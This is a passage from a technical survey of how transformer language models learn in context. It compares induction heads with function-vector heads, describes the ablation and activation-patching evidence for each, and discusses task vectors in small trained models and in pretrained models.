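This is the function-vector score. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring heads out of 448 and summed their average outputs to get the function vector, $v_t=\sum_{a}\bar a^{\,t}$. They then added $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives accuracy averaged over six tasks.

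| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples + vector | No examples | No examples + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These percentages count only queries that the model gets right with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot success the vector recovers. The last two columns are more informative because a model can guess some tasks even from shuffled examples. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it.

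Adding the vector in late layers has much less effect. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers a computation in later layers and does not itself contain the answer. On this account, function-vector heads identify the task and other parts of the network carry it out.

### Two scores for every head

Yin and Steinhardt computed both scores for every attention head in their 12 models: seven from the Pythia family (open models with published checkpoints), four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. For the induction score they repeated a string of 50 random tokens, $r_1\dots r_{50}\,r'_1\dots r'_{50}$, and measured how much attention each token in the second copy pays to the token after its first occurrence:

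$$S_{\text{I}}(a)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} a\big(r'_i\to r_{i+1}\big).$$

The score lies between 0 and 1, and they averaged it over 1,000 such sequences.

In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no head in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. Zero overlap is limited evidence that the two kinds of head are separate, since in four of the 12 models the top 2% is at most three heads. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 2%. The scores are also related, since in most models the top function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and the top induction heads rank about as high on function-vector score. Function-vector heads tend to be in slightly deeper layers than induction heads.

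### What ablation does to each measure

Yin and Steinhardt then ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, replacing each head's output with its average over the task prompts. Replacing it with zeros or with another head's output led to the same conclusions. They computed function-vector scores on 26 tasks and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 others, to keep the test tasks separate from those used to select heads.

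Simply removing the highest-scoring induction heads or function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads had the larger effect, but the gap narrowed as more heads were removed, because the two sets shared more heads as they grew.

They therefore repeated the ablations, but when removing induction heads they skipped any head in the top 2% for function-vector score, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially, and the gap between the two widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy.

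The opposite pattern for token-loss difference was less consistent. In the smallest models, ablating induction heads or function-vector heads had no noticeably larger effect than ablating random heads. In the larger models, ablating induction heads had a larger effect than ablating function-vector heads, but the gap shrank as models grew.

The comparison of few-shot accuracy somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt select these heads by their causal effect on few-shot prompts, but select induction heads only by where they attend on meaningless text. Using separate test tasks does not remove this advantage, because the prompts still have the same form. The importance of function-vector heads for few-shot prompts is therefore partly a result of the selection method. The surprising result is that heads with high induction scores matter so little once the exclusion rule applies.

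Ablation might still understate the role of induction heads because of backup heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much better a model predicts random tokens the second time they appear. Five heads that stood out by their behaviour accounted for only 60.8% of this gain. Most of the rest came from components that had almost no effect when ablated one at a time. Removing the top 1% or 2% of induction heads may therefore leave much of the copying intact. This is less of a problem when the top 20% are removed, and function-vector heads were tested the same way.

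The function-vector score also has limitations. It was very low throughout Pythia 70M and Llama 2, and adding function vectors did not restore accuracy on shuffled prompts in Pythia 2.8B. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the size of each head relative to the model may explain some of this. The ordering of the two ablations nevertheless held in all 12 models, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same ordering for few-shot performance in models with unusual layer structures.

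### Why earlier studies disagreed

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why others had attributed in-context learning to induction heads: a different way of measuring it, the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, and a focus on small models. All three apply to the work of Olsson and colleagues.

Not all of these explanations apply to the two earlier studies that tested how induction heads affect few-shot accuracy. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal et al., 2023) used a 66-billion-parameter model, about nine times the size of the largest one Yin and Steinhardt used. The other study is *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-Context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024). Yin and Steinhardt report that both studies found a significant loss of few-shot accuracy after removing induction heads, and their own first round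 of ablations showed the same. The choice of measure therefore cannot explain the disagreement with either study, and model size cannot explain the disagreement with Bansal et al., which leaves the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads as the remaining explanation.

The overlap explanation is convincing for heads that score high on only one measure, but less so for heads that score high on both. Removing heads that score high on both hurts performance, and Yin and Steinhardt attribute this to their function-vector ability, because heads with only that ability matter and heads with only the induction ability do not. But a head could need both abilities to contribute, and the exclusion rule cannot detect this because it keeps such heads out of the ablation.

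The choice of task may also matter. Few-shot tasks are called extractive if the answer appears in the prompt, as when the model has to pick the fruit from a list of words, and abstractive if the model has to supply a new word, as in translation. Induction heads have an obvious use in extractive tasks, and Crosbie and Shutova's title refers to "pattern matching", which is narrower than in-context learning as a whole. Averaging over a mixed set of tasks can hide an effect that occurs in only a few of them.

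### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads at eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Strong induction heads were present from about step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many heads that finished as function-vector heads had early induction scores comparable to those of dedicated induction heads, but these scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head that finished as an induction head had a high function-vector score at any checkpoint.

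They consider two explanations. They favour the first, that induction is a stepping stone, a simpler mechanism that the model learns early and partly replaces once it has a better one. This would explain why few-shot accuracy starts to rise at about the time induction heads appear, long before function-vector heads do, but it does not explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. The second is that function-vector heads do several jobs at once, and their induction scores fall as their attention spreads over more of these jobs. If so, pure function-vector heads should matter less than mixed ones, yet removing heads without high induction scores reduces accuracy considerably.

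Checkpoints can show that one event came before another, but not whether the first was necessary for the second. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training two one-billion-parameter models on the same text with the Pythia settings. For one model, they excluded from the loss every token that literal induction could predict, meaning every token that completed a pair already seen in the same context. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss, though the model could still read them.

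| | Ordinary training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with an induction-type attention score above 80% (of 128) | 12 | 1 |
| Accuracy on 34 abstractive tasks, five examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, when no example contains the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The second model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the first's. Its few-shot accuracy on abstractive tasks hardly differed, and was higher when the examples could not reveal the answer. Function-vector heads still formed in it and had a causal effect. Therefore, at least at this scale, function-vector heads can form without many strong induction heads forming first.

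A weaker version of the stepping-stone idea is still possible, because training did not completely eliminate induction-type attention. In the second model, however, six of the ten heads that attended most like induction heads lowered the probability of the token they attended to. Accuracy is also low in absolute terms, and the main comparison uses only one training run per condition, though two further seeds gave similar results.

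The same experiment supports the distinction between the two measures of in-context learning. In the copy-suppressed model, token-loss difference worsened during training while few-shot ability grew. When Şahin and colleagues computed token-loss difference only on tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden jump in the ordinary model disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable.

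### Induction over something other than tokens

Defenders of induction heads can reply that function-vector heads are also induction heads, but work on something more abstract than tokens. Todd and colleagues noticed that their top function-vector heads in GPT-J resemble induction heads in attending mainly to the outputs of the examples, although not all of them act like induction heads on other text with repeated tokens.

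Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3 70B sequences of arbitrary tokens that follow either an ABA or an ABB rule. For example, the ABA prompt "cat red cat, sun nine sun, pen dog" should continue with "pen". Literal induction doesn't help here, because "dog" has not occurred before. With two examples, the model was right 95% of the time.

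To find the heads responsible, they copied activations between prompts in which the rule differed but the answer did not. Compare these two, shortened to one example each:

- "cat red cat, pen dog" follows ABA, and the answer is "pen".
- "red cat cat, dog pen" follows ABB, and the answer is again "pen".

Copying a head's output from the second prompt into the first leaves the answer at "pen" if the head carries the word, but changes it to "dog" if the head carries "repeat the second item". Yang and colleagues found heads in the middle layers that push the answer towards "dog", and call them symbolic induction heads. Earlier heads mark which role each token plays in its example, symbolic induction heads predict the next role, and later heads look up the token in that role.

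Across all heads, the symbolic induction score correlated at 0.82 with the function-vector score and at only 0.13 with the standard induction score. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same heads. The 0.82 correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they computed the function-vector scores on the same ABA and ABB task. Two measures of a head's causal effect at the last position of such prompts would probably agree whatever the head was doing. A better test would use function-vector scores computed on translation or antonym prompts.

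*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes another case with an induction-like structure. In off-by-one addition, the examples are sums whose answers are all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and the model should answer 3 + 3 with 7. This answer need not appear in the prompt. The paper identifies a group of heads that carry the function "add one" from the examples to the new sum. They write it at the equals sign, each contributing a different part.

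Some attention heads may also copy word meanings. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) looked for heads that copy whole words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". It selected heads whose output just before the word begins already raises the probability of the word's second token. These concept induction heads attend to the end of the earlier word, where models tend to store its meaning, and they barely overlap with the heads that copy token by token.

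Removing token induction heads from Llama 2 7B left it unable to copy nonsense but still able to translate and produce synonyms and antonyms. Removing concept induction heads had the opposite effect. With 32 token induction heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. The results for token heads were less clear in Pythia 6.9B, the study's only model from the family that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training.

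In Feucht and colleagues' translation experiments, concept induction heads carried the word to translate and function-vector heads carried the language to translate it into, even though the same head scored highest for both kinds in each of the two Llama models. When they copied the output of concept heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one, the model gave the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. When they copied the output of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model translated the German prompt's word into English.

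The looser rule that Olsson and colleagues proposed is therefore well supported as a description of how language models move word meanings around. As an account of function-vector heads, it is plausible for rule-following sequences and unproven for most other tasks. Accepting it also means giving up much of the original claim, because Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, and that test does not pick out the heads that matter most for few-shot accuracy. One can call those heads abstract induction heads, but few-shot prompting requires some head to bring information forward from the examples, and if the definition covers any such head, the claim becomes nearly impossible to refute.

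### Toy models of the copying circuit

Many theoretical studies focus on the literal induction circuit because it is simple enough to analyse completely. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that when a modified transformer is trained on a minimal task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace. In their experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head, and the time it took to emerge grew with the square of the context length.

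Results of this kind concern a mechanism that pretrained models have. They are best tested on behaviour that depends on literal copying, such as repeating random tokens, or on token-loss difference in ordinary text. Few-shot translation is a poor test, because a language model can apparently lose most of its strong induction heads and still translate from examples.

If literal copying can solve a toy task, training does not reward function-vector heads, which encode the task, so their absence from the trained model is not evidence about whether transformers tend to develop them. A synthetic task for studying how these heads form would need several possible mappings from input to output, examples that reveal which one applies, and an answer that does not appear in the prompt. Model size may matter too. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, which is already much larger than most toy transformers,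 induction heads and function-vector heads contributed about equally to few-shot accuracy, so even a small model that closely resembles a full-size language model could give the wrong impression of which kind matters at scale.

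## Small trained transformers compared with circuits in pretrained models

Ablating function-vector heads shows that they matter, but not how information from the examples reaches them or how the model then produces an answer. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, trace the whole path for one narrow kind of prompt in three pretrained models. They then build the circuit by hand and train a small transformer to see whether it develops the same parts. Researchers first found task vectors in language models too, but several later studies work out how these vectors behave in small models and then test whether they behave the same way in language models.

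### One prompt through the circuit

The task is to label sentences with words that have no relevant meaning. Here is a made-up prompt in the same format:

```
The bread is still warm -> foo
A slow and gloomy film -> bar
The best novel of the year -> bar
Rice goes well with fish -> foo
The soup needs more salt ->
```

Gao and Gao tested Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, all without instruction tuning, on prompts containing up to twelve labeled examples. For instance, if sentences about food are labeled "foo" and reviews are labeled "bar", the correct answer for a new sentence about food is "foo". The layer and head numbers below are for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers with 32 heads each.

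By the upper layers, the residual stream at each label token holds a key and a value, and Gao and Gao call it a slot. The value is the label itself. The key is the class of the preceding sentence, which about twenty "writer" heads in layers 10 to 23 copy to the label token.

| Slot | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | food | foo |
| 2 | review | bar |
| 3 | review | bar |
| 4 | food | foo |

At the final arrow, two heads supply much of the information about the new sentence's class. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare that class with the keys and copy the values from the slots that match, here the first and the fourth. They work like induction heads that match on a class instead of a token. About two dozen other heads, the "brakes", lower the probability of the most recent label. In this prompt that label is "foo", the right answer, so the brakes make the right answer less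 likely, but across many prompts they offset the readers' preference for recent slots.

The readers do not always read. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing to copy still has to attend somewhere, and these heads attend to the first token of the prompt, the attention sink. Suppose that $k$ of the $N$ slots match, and that a reader gives each of them a score of $s$, every other slot a score of 0 and the sink a score of $s_0$. If $r$ covers all other positions, the fraction of attention that reaches the right slots is

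$$A=\frac{k\,e^{s}}{k\,e^{s}+N-k+r+e^{s_0}} .$$

With two matching slots out of four, $s=2$, $r=1$ and $s_0=3$, this comes to 39%. Lowering the sink's score to 0 raises it to 79%.

Gao and Gao found a signal that has this effect, which they call the gate. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect labels that have occurred before, and later heads combine their output into a single direction in the residual stream at the final arrow. When no label repeats, the signal is absent and the readers attend mostly to the sink. Adding the direction to such a prompt lowered the sink's score relative to the matching slots by 1.75 to 3.65 in three prominent readers.

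### What the interventions establish

Gao and Gao measure performance by the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) means the model considers the right label about seven times as probable. These are some of the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Intervention | Change in margin | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Give one example a sentence of the other class | −2.87 | +0.08 (new sentence, same class) |
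| Copy the two query heads' outputs from a prompt whose query has the other class | −0.53 | less than 0.05 (two random heads) |
| Ablate twenty readers | −0.74 | +0.02 (twenty random heads) |
| Ablate 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 (24 random heads) |

There is strong evidence that slots store the label as a value. When Gao and Gao exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the value vectors at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of the effect. Copying both keys and values in every layer reproduced the exchange exactly, but Gao and Gao prove that this would happen even in an untrained transformer, because the two prompts differ only at the label tokens.

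The evidence for the key is less complete. After the sentence was changed, the keys of the eight sharpest readers accounted for −0.55 of the −2.87 nats, while their values moved the margin slightly in the opposite direction. The paper also attributes −2.35 to the keys in layers 21 to 29, but its results table gives that number for keys and values together.

To measure how much of the answer passes through the readers, Gao and Gao again changed the class of one example's sentence, then copied only the outputs of twenty readers from the changed prompt into the original. With rare words as labels, the results were:

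| Model | Effect of the whole change | Effect of the readers' outputs alone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −1.80 | −1.08 | 60% |
| SmolLM3-3B | −2.05 | −2.16 | 105% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.92 | −0.86 | 45% |

A share can exceed 100% because other components can have the opposite effect, so these shares are not portions of a fixed total. The 60% for Qwen measures how far the readers' outputs alone can change the answer, and the other 40% does not necessarily bypass them.

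The gate is the least settled part. Ablating the sixteen detector heads cut the repeat signal from 18.3 to −0.3 in one experiment, but only from 18 to 13 in another that Gao and Gao describe as the same ablation. Adding the gate direction raised the margin by 0.58 nats on prompts without repeated labels. The margin still rose by 0.43 nats when they removed the direction from the inputs to the twenty readers' queries, so most of its effect comes through paths they did not identify.

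Gao and Gao also tested whether the circuit suffices by replacing the output of every head outside it at the final arrow. With only the circuit's 189 heads left, the margin rose by 0.89 nats for symbol labels and 1.26 for rare words, from about 0.55 and 1.14 in the intact model. They explain that the replaced heads act, on balance, as further brakes on the margin. But a circuit that more than doubles the margin does not quite reproduce the model's behaviour, and the test leaves the rest of the network intact while the model builds the slots.

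### Retrieval or a gradient step

Gao and Gao conclude that in-context learning in this setting is retrieval, in which the model looks up a class and copies a label, with no step that resembles a gradient update. But in the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, a first gradient step from zero weights adds up the examples' outputs, weighted by how similar each input is to the query. With classes as inputs and labels as outputs, that also describes a reader head, apart from the softmax. The two accounts differ only from the second step, when a gradient-descent model would copy the remaining errors on the examples instead of their labels. The interventions on the slots do not test for such errors, so they support retrieval but do not rule out a single gradient step of this kind.

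### How much the three models share

Gao and Gao separate the parts that follow from the transformer architecture from those that training could have arranged differently. Softmax attention weights must sum to one, and attention can match a class stored at a label token only through that token's key. They expect the architectural parts in any transformer and would count a model that did the task without them as a refutation. Finding these parts in three models is therefore modest evidence for the circuit. The readers, brakes and gate are more informative because training could have arranged them differently.

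All three models have readers and heads that suppress recent labels (brakes), but the details differ considerably. When no label repeated, Llama still gave a label on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen. In Llama, the heads with the highest induction scores kept the readers attending to the sink, and ablating those heads raised the margin by about a nat. Ablating any single Llama head changed the margin by at most 0.12, but ablating 24 brakes together raised it by 1.90. Gao and Gao count a link as replicated if an intervention has the same sign in another model and clearly exceeds its control, even if the effect size differs threefold. By that standard, the algorithm is much the same in all three models, though its implementation varies.

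They also found readers, brakes and a working gate in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues (2023) had reported that only large models follow examples whose labels contradict their meaning, such as "animal" for sentences about food. In the Qwen3 series, the margin on such prompts rose with model size from −0.03 to +1.05 nats, but the smallest model already had all of these components. In larger models, the readers were stronger and the brakes suppressed more of the words' ordinary meaning. Results from four models cannot show that these differences caused the margin to rise, but they are evidence against the idea that a new component appears at large scale.

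### Building the circuit and training it from scratch

Gao and Gao first set the weights of a three-layer transformer by hand. The model has writers, a repeat detector, a gate and readers, and it responds to ablation much as Qwen does. Disabling the detector sent 54% of the readers' attention to the sink and cut the margin from 0.83 to 0.39. Adding the gate signal back restored the margin. Like the weight constructions for gradient descent, the hand-set model proves only that the mechanism is possible.

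They then trained a four-layer model with 3.4 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 48 words, each belonging to two of eight hidden classes. A "sentence" is three words with exactly one class in common, and each prompt uses newly drawn labels from a set of 32. This is close to the kind of task needed to study function-vector heads, because the model has to infer a new mapping in each prompt and cannot find the answer by matching tokens.

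The small model learned the task abruptly, between 8,000 and 30,000 steps. Swapping the contents of a slot changed the model's margin by 7 to 11 nats. One or two heads in the last layer acted as readers, and so few were needed because a single head could change the output enough. In Qwen, no head directly contributes more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads.

The first models Gao and Gao trained did not develop a gate. They reasoned that the training data made one unnecessary, since the examples always determined the answer even when no label repeated. They then trained more models on data where, if no label repeated, the answer was a random label absent from the examples. Four of five runs learned the task, and all four developed a gate.

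| Training data | Margin, no repeats | Margin, repeats | Accuracy of the repeat direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples always determine the answer | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.60 |
| Labels always repeat | 10.3 | 10.4 | 0.54 |
| Answer is random unless labels repeat | 1.8–2.3 | 8.7–9.1 | 0.81–1.00 |

The first two rows show one run each. The last column gives the accuracy of a direction in the residual stream at distinguishing the two kinds of prompt, where chance is 0.5.

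The low margin in the third row is unsurprising, because the training data rewarded it. The more informative result is that the repeat direction could control the margin. Pushing activations along this direction closed the gate in one of the four runs, opened it in another, did both in a third, and had almost no effect in the fourth.

Small models were useful here because Gao and Gao could train them with and without the suspected cause, whereas they could not retrain Qwen without it. They explain the gate in language models by arguing that labels which never repeat do not establish a consistent mapping, so copying one would often be a mistake. That seems plausible, but nobody has checked whether such copying would be wrong often enough in ordinary text for training to produce a gate. The experiment also provides little evidence about brakes, which Gao and Gao do not report finding in the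 small model.

### The order in which the parts appear

Gao and Gao tested public checkpoints of OLMo-2 language models, six from the 1-billion-parameter model and five from the 7-billion-parameter model, with thirty prompts per data point. They report that the models first copy a repeated label, later withhold a label when none repeats, and finally retrieve by class.

| Ability | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
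|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | Present at 21 billion tokens, the first checkpoint | Present at 42 billion tokens, the first checkpoint |
| Withholding a label | Appears between 315 and 839 billion tokens | Present at the first checkpoint |
| Retrieval by class | Never appears | Present by 630 billion tokens |

Neither model goes through all three stages. The smaller model shows copying before withholding, and the larger one shows both before retrieval, so the full order comes from combining them. The evidence for retrieval is also weak. It rests on a positive margin when no label repeats, and at 630 billion tokens the 7B model answered 20 of 30 such prompts correctly (67%). A model choosing between two labels at random would do at least as well about one time in twenty.

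Gao and Gao say that the 1B model never learns the task because it never develops readers. But their checkpoint test measures margins, not attention to matching slots, so they infer the lack of readers from the same failure it is meant to explain. Size alone wouldn't explain a lack of readers either, since the smaller Qwen3-0.6B has them. In the trained 1B model, ablating the repeat detectors also made labels more common on prompts without repeats, the opposite of the effect expected from the Qwen circuit.

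### Predictions that failed

Gao and Gao wrote down several predictions before testing them. They fitted the attention formula on twelve-example prompts, and it predicted the reader heads' behaviour with one slot per class quite well, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. On eighteen-example prompts the errors were 0.15 and 0.13, about twice the limit they had set. The formula predicted too much attention because it adds weight for every additional match, whereas each head put a nearly fixed amount of attention on matching slots, however many there were.

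They also expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes, but the brakes barely changed, and the effect of ablating the readers roughly tripled. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin, but even larger boosts could not make up for the loss of the other seventeen. The circuit needs many readers partly because each has a weak output, and apparently also because they carry different information.

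These results cover only tasks with two classes, short sentences and at most twelve examples. Even there, success also depends on what the model can already represent. The model never formed usable keys for rules about parity or the third letter of a word, however many examples were given. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class information into both the slots and the query by hand, accuracy on parity rose from 50% to 71%. This limit does not appear in a regression testbed because the experimenter supplies the inputs in a usable form.

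### Task vectors in small models

Gao and Gao compare the signal from their two query heads to a function vector. But their signal changes with the class of the query, while a function vector stays the same for every query in a task. Their finding is therefore separate from the question of whether one vector can hold a whole task, which small models can help to answer.

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) applies methods developed for extracting task vectors from language models to small transformers trained from scratch, including some trained on linear regression. Task vectors emerged but were noisy, and the paper proposes a training method that encourages cleaner ones.

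Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, derive such vectors in transformers with linear attention. Their prompts contain separate tokens for each input, arrow and output. At certain critical points of training, the first layer merges each input with its output and also writes a weighted sum of all the examples at the arrows. With inputs as the columns of $X$, outputs as the columns of $Y$ and weights $\beta$, the sum holds $X\beta$ and $Y\beta$. Inserting it into a prompt without examples is then like supplying one blended example, and a gradient step on that example gives the weight matrix

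$$W'\propto (Y\beta)(X\beta)^\top .$$

This matrix has rank one, which makes some tasks impossible. Suppose the task is to switch the case of a letter, and let $(1,0)$ stand for "a" and $(0,1)$ for "A". The two examples are a → A and A → a. Blending them equally gives $(1,1)\to(1,1)$, so for the query "a" the prediction is proportional to $(1,1)$, a tie between "a" and "A". The same kind of step on the two separate examples gives the correct matrix, which swaps the coordinates. Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can map $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$ only if $y=x$ or $y=-x$.

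### Do language models fail on the same tasks?

To find out, Dong and colleagues gave Llama-7B tasks in one direction and then in both directions at once.

| Task | One way: examples | One way: task vector | Both ways: examples | Both ways: task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case → upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English → French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Present → gerund | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
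| Singular → plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Copying and antonyms work the same way in both directions. The task vector scored 0.98 on copying and 0.73 on antonyms, compared with 1.00 and 0.83 for ordinary examples. Dong and colleagues see these tasks as the two exceptions in their proof, with copying as $y=x$ and antonyms as $y=-x$. On the case task, the vector made the model produce the right letter but not reliably the right case, as in the blended example. The French task is a less useful test because the model did poorly even with ordinary examples.

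I don't think the rank-one argument explains these failures. A rank-one matrix sends every input to a multiple of the same vector, so it cannot turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" either. Yet a single task vector let Llama capitalise letters with 91% accuracy and copy them with 98%. Taken literally, the theory rules out these successes as well. Llama's later layers must compute most of the mapping, with the vector selecting which mapping they compute.

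In *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) analyse another possibility, in which the model adds the task vector $a$ to the query, so that $y\approx x+a$. The same vector can then map every country to its capital. A two-way task would need both $y=x+a$ and $x=y+a$, so $a$ would have to be zero and the model could only copy the query. This accounts for the one-way successes and the two-way failures, but not for the results on antonyms.

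Bu and colleagues also prove that their simplified transformer forms the task vector when trained on question–answer sentences but not when trained on prompts made of word–label pairs. The in-context objective may therefore not be the best way to produce a task vector. However, the proof depends on a particular model of words and concepts, and the linear transformers of Dong and colleagues do form a task vector when trained on example pairs.

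Dong and colleagues tested whether several task vectors work better than one by replacing the activation at every arrow in a few-shot prompt, using a different task vector for each. On two-way tasks with one example, Llama-13B's accuracy was 44.8% without task vectors, 60.4% with one and 61.8% with several. Most of the gain came from the first vector, so adding more does little to overcome the limit of using one.

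### Known and new tasks in separate subspaces

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, connect task vectors with the Bayesian account. They trained small transformers on dice with different biases, on linear regression and on Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before. For training task $k$, the task vector $\theta_k$ is the average hidden state on that task after a long context, minus the average over all tasks. With a shorter context, the hidden state is roughly

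$$h_t\approx \mu_t+\sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k+\nu_{s_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the overall average, $\nu_{s_t}$ encodes the current token, and the weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are non-negative and sum to one. With three tasks, the task component lies inside a triangle. It starts near the centre and moves towards one corner as evidence accumulates, and the weights closely follow the correct posterior probabilities. When Yan and colleagues moved the hidden state to a random point in the triangle, the outputs shifted towards the corresponding mixture of tasks.

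After training on three common tasks and many rare ones, the models handled new tasks through a different set of directions, nearly perpendicular to this triangle. In the regression model, removing the task-vector directions erased 84% of the benefit of context on common tasks and none on new ones. Removing the other directions erased 3% of the benefit on common tasks and 85% on new ones. One small network can thus recognise old tasks and learn new ones using largely separate parts of its residual stream.

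Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 word tasks from the work on function vectors, such as antonyms and English–French translation, and created new tasks by making an unnatural change to the input or answer of these tasks. In all models except Gemma-3-4B, hidden states for the ordinary tasks moved towards the corresponding task vector as examples accumulated, most clearly in the middle layers. Hidden states for the altered tasks stayed almost perpendicular to the task vectors.

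The second finding is weaker than it looks because three task vectors span only a plane, and in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any unrelated direction is nearly perpendicular to a given plane. Yan and colleagues raise this problem for their small models and address it by showing that removing the second set of directions specifically damages performance on new tasks. They did not run this kind of intervention on the pretrained models, and they describe the evidence from those models as observational. It shows that altered tasks don't use the ordinary task vectors, but not that a second subspace supports learning those tasks.

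The geometry also requires that a short summary of the context be enough to predict what comes next. Yan and colleagues trained another model on text with hidden bracket strings, where the right continuation can depend on brackets arbitrarily far back. The task and the last three brackets left much of the variation in this model's hidden states unexplained, so it had no stable task vector. Natural language also has long-range dependencies, and it is an open question which parts of it can be summarized this briefly.

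### Task representations that come and go

In the dice and Markov models, every token is a prediction for the current task, so the model needs to represent the task at every position. But most tokens in a few-shot prompt are not answers. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested where Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters represent the task, and repeated the main tests on Qwen3.

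At each formatting token, such as "Q", "A" and the colons, they tested whether a linear classifier could tell which of 14 tasks the prompt contained, and whether copying the token's activation into a prompt without examples made the model do the task. After the first complete example, the classifier succeeded at nearly every formatting token, partly because different tasks use different words. Copying usually worked only for the colon just before the answer. So a classifier can detect a task in a hidden state that does not, on its own, make the model do the task. This is a good reason to use interventions to test the geometry described by Yan and colleagues as well.

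At that last colon, vectors from prompts with more examples worked better on 12 of the 14 tasks. The exceptions were counting the colours or fruits in a short list. On these tasks, the copied vector recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy even with 32 examples in the source prompt, perhaps because counting needs intermediate results that one vector at one layer does not hold.

The effect of a copied vector could also fade within a single answer. When the model had to perform a different task on each of several words, the vector from the colon helped mainly with the first task. Activations that carried each later task appeared at the comma before its answer, but copying only the comma activations did not fully restore performance. Li and colleagues suggest that the later tasks are spread over the colon and the commas. Their method replaces one activation in one layer at a time, so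 it may miss tasks that the model represents across several layers.

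## Whether natural text has the properties that produce in-context learning in synthetic data

Gao and Gao's small models developed a gate only when it helped them on their training data. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied which properties of training data lead to in-context learning as a whole. They found several that natural language also has, and suggested that these may explain why language models learn in context. However, their experiments used pictures of handwritten characters.

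### Handwritten characters with fixed labels

The pictures come from Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Chan and colleagues gave every character a number as its label and kept that number throughout training. A training sequence has eight image–label pairs and then a query image, whose label the model has to predict. In these made-up sequences, letters stand for the images:

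| Sequence | Context | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty training sequence | K 417, M 52, K 417, R 988, M 52, M 52, T 1203, K 417 | K | 417 |
| Non-bursty training sequence | D 77, R 988, W 640, B 15, T 1203, H 301, M 52, P 866 | K | 417 |
| Test of in-context learning | X 0, Y 1, Y 1, X 0, X 0, Y 1, X 0, Y 1 | Y | 1 |

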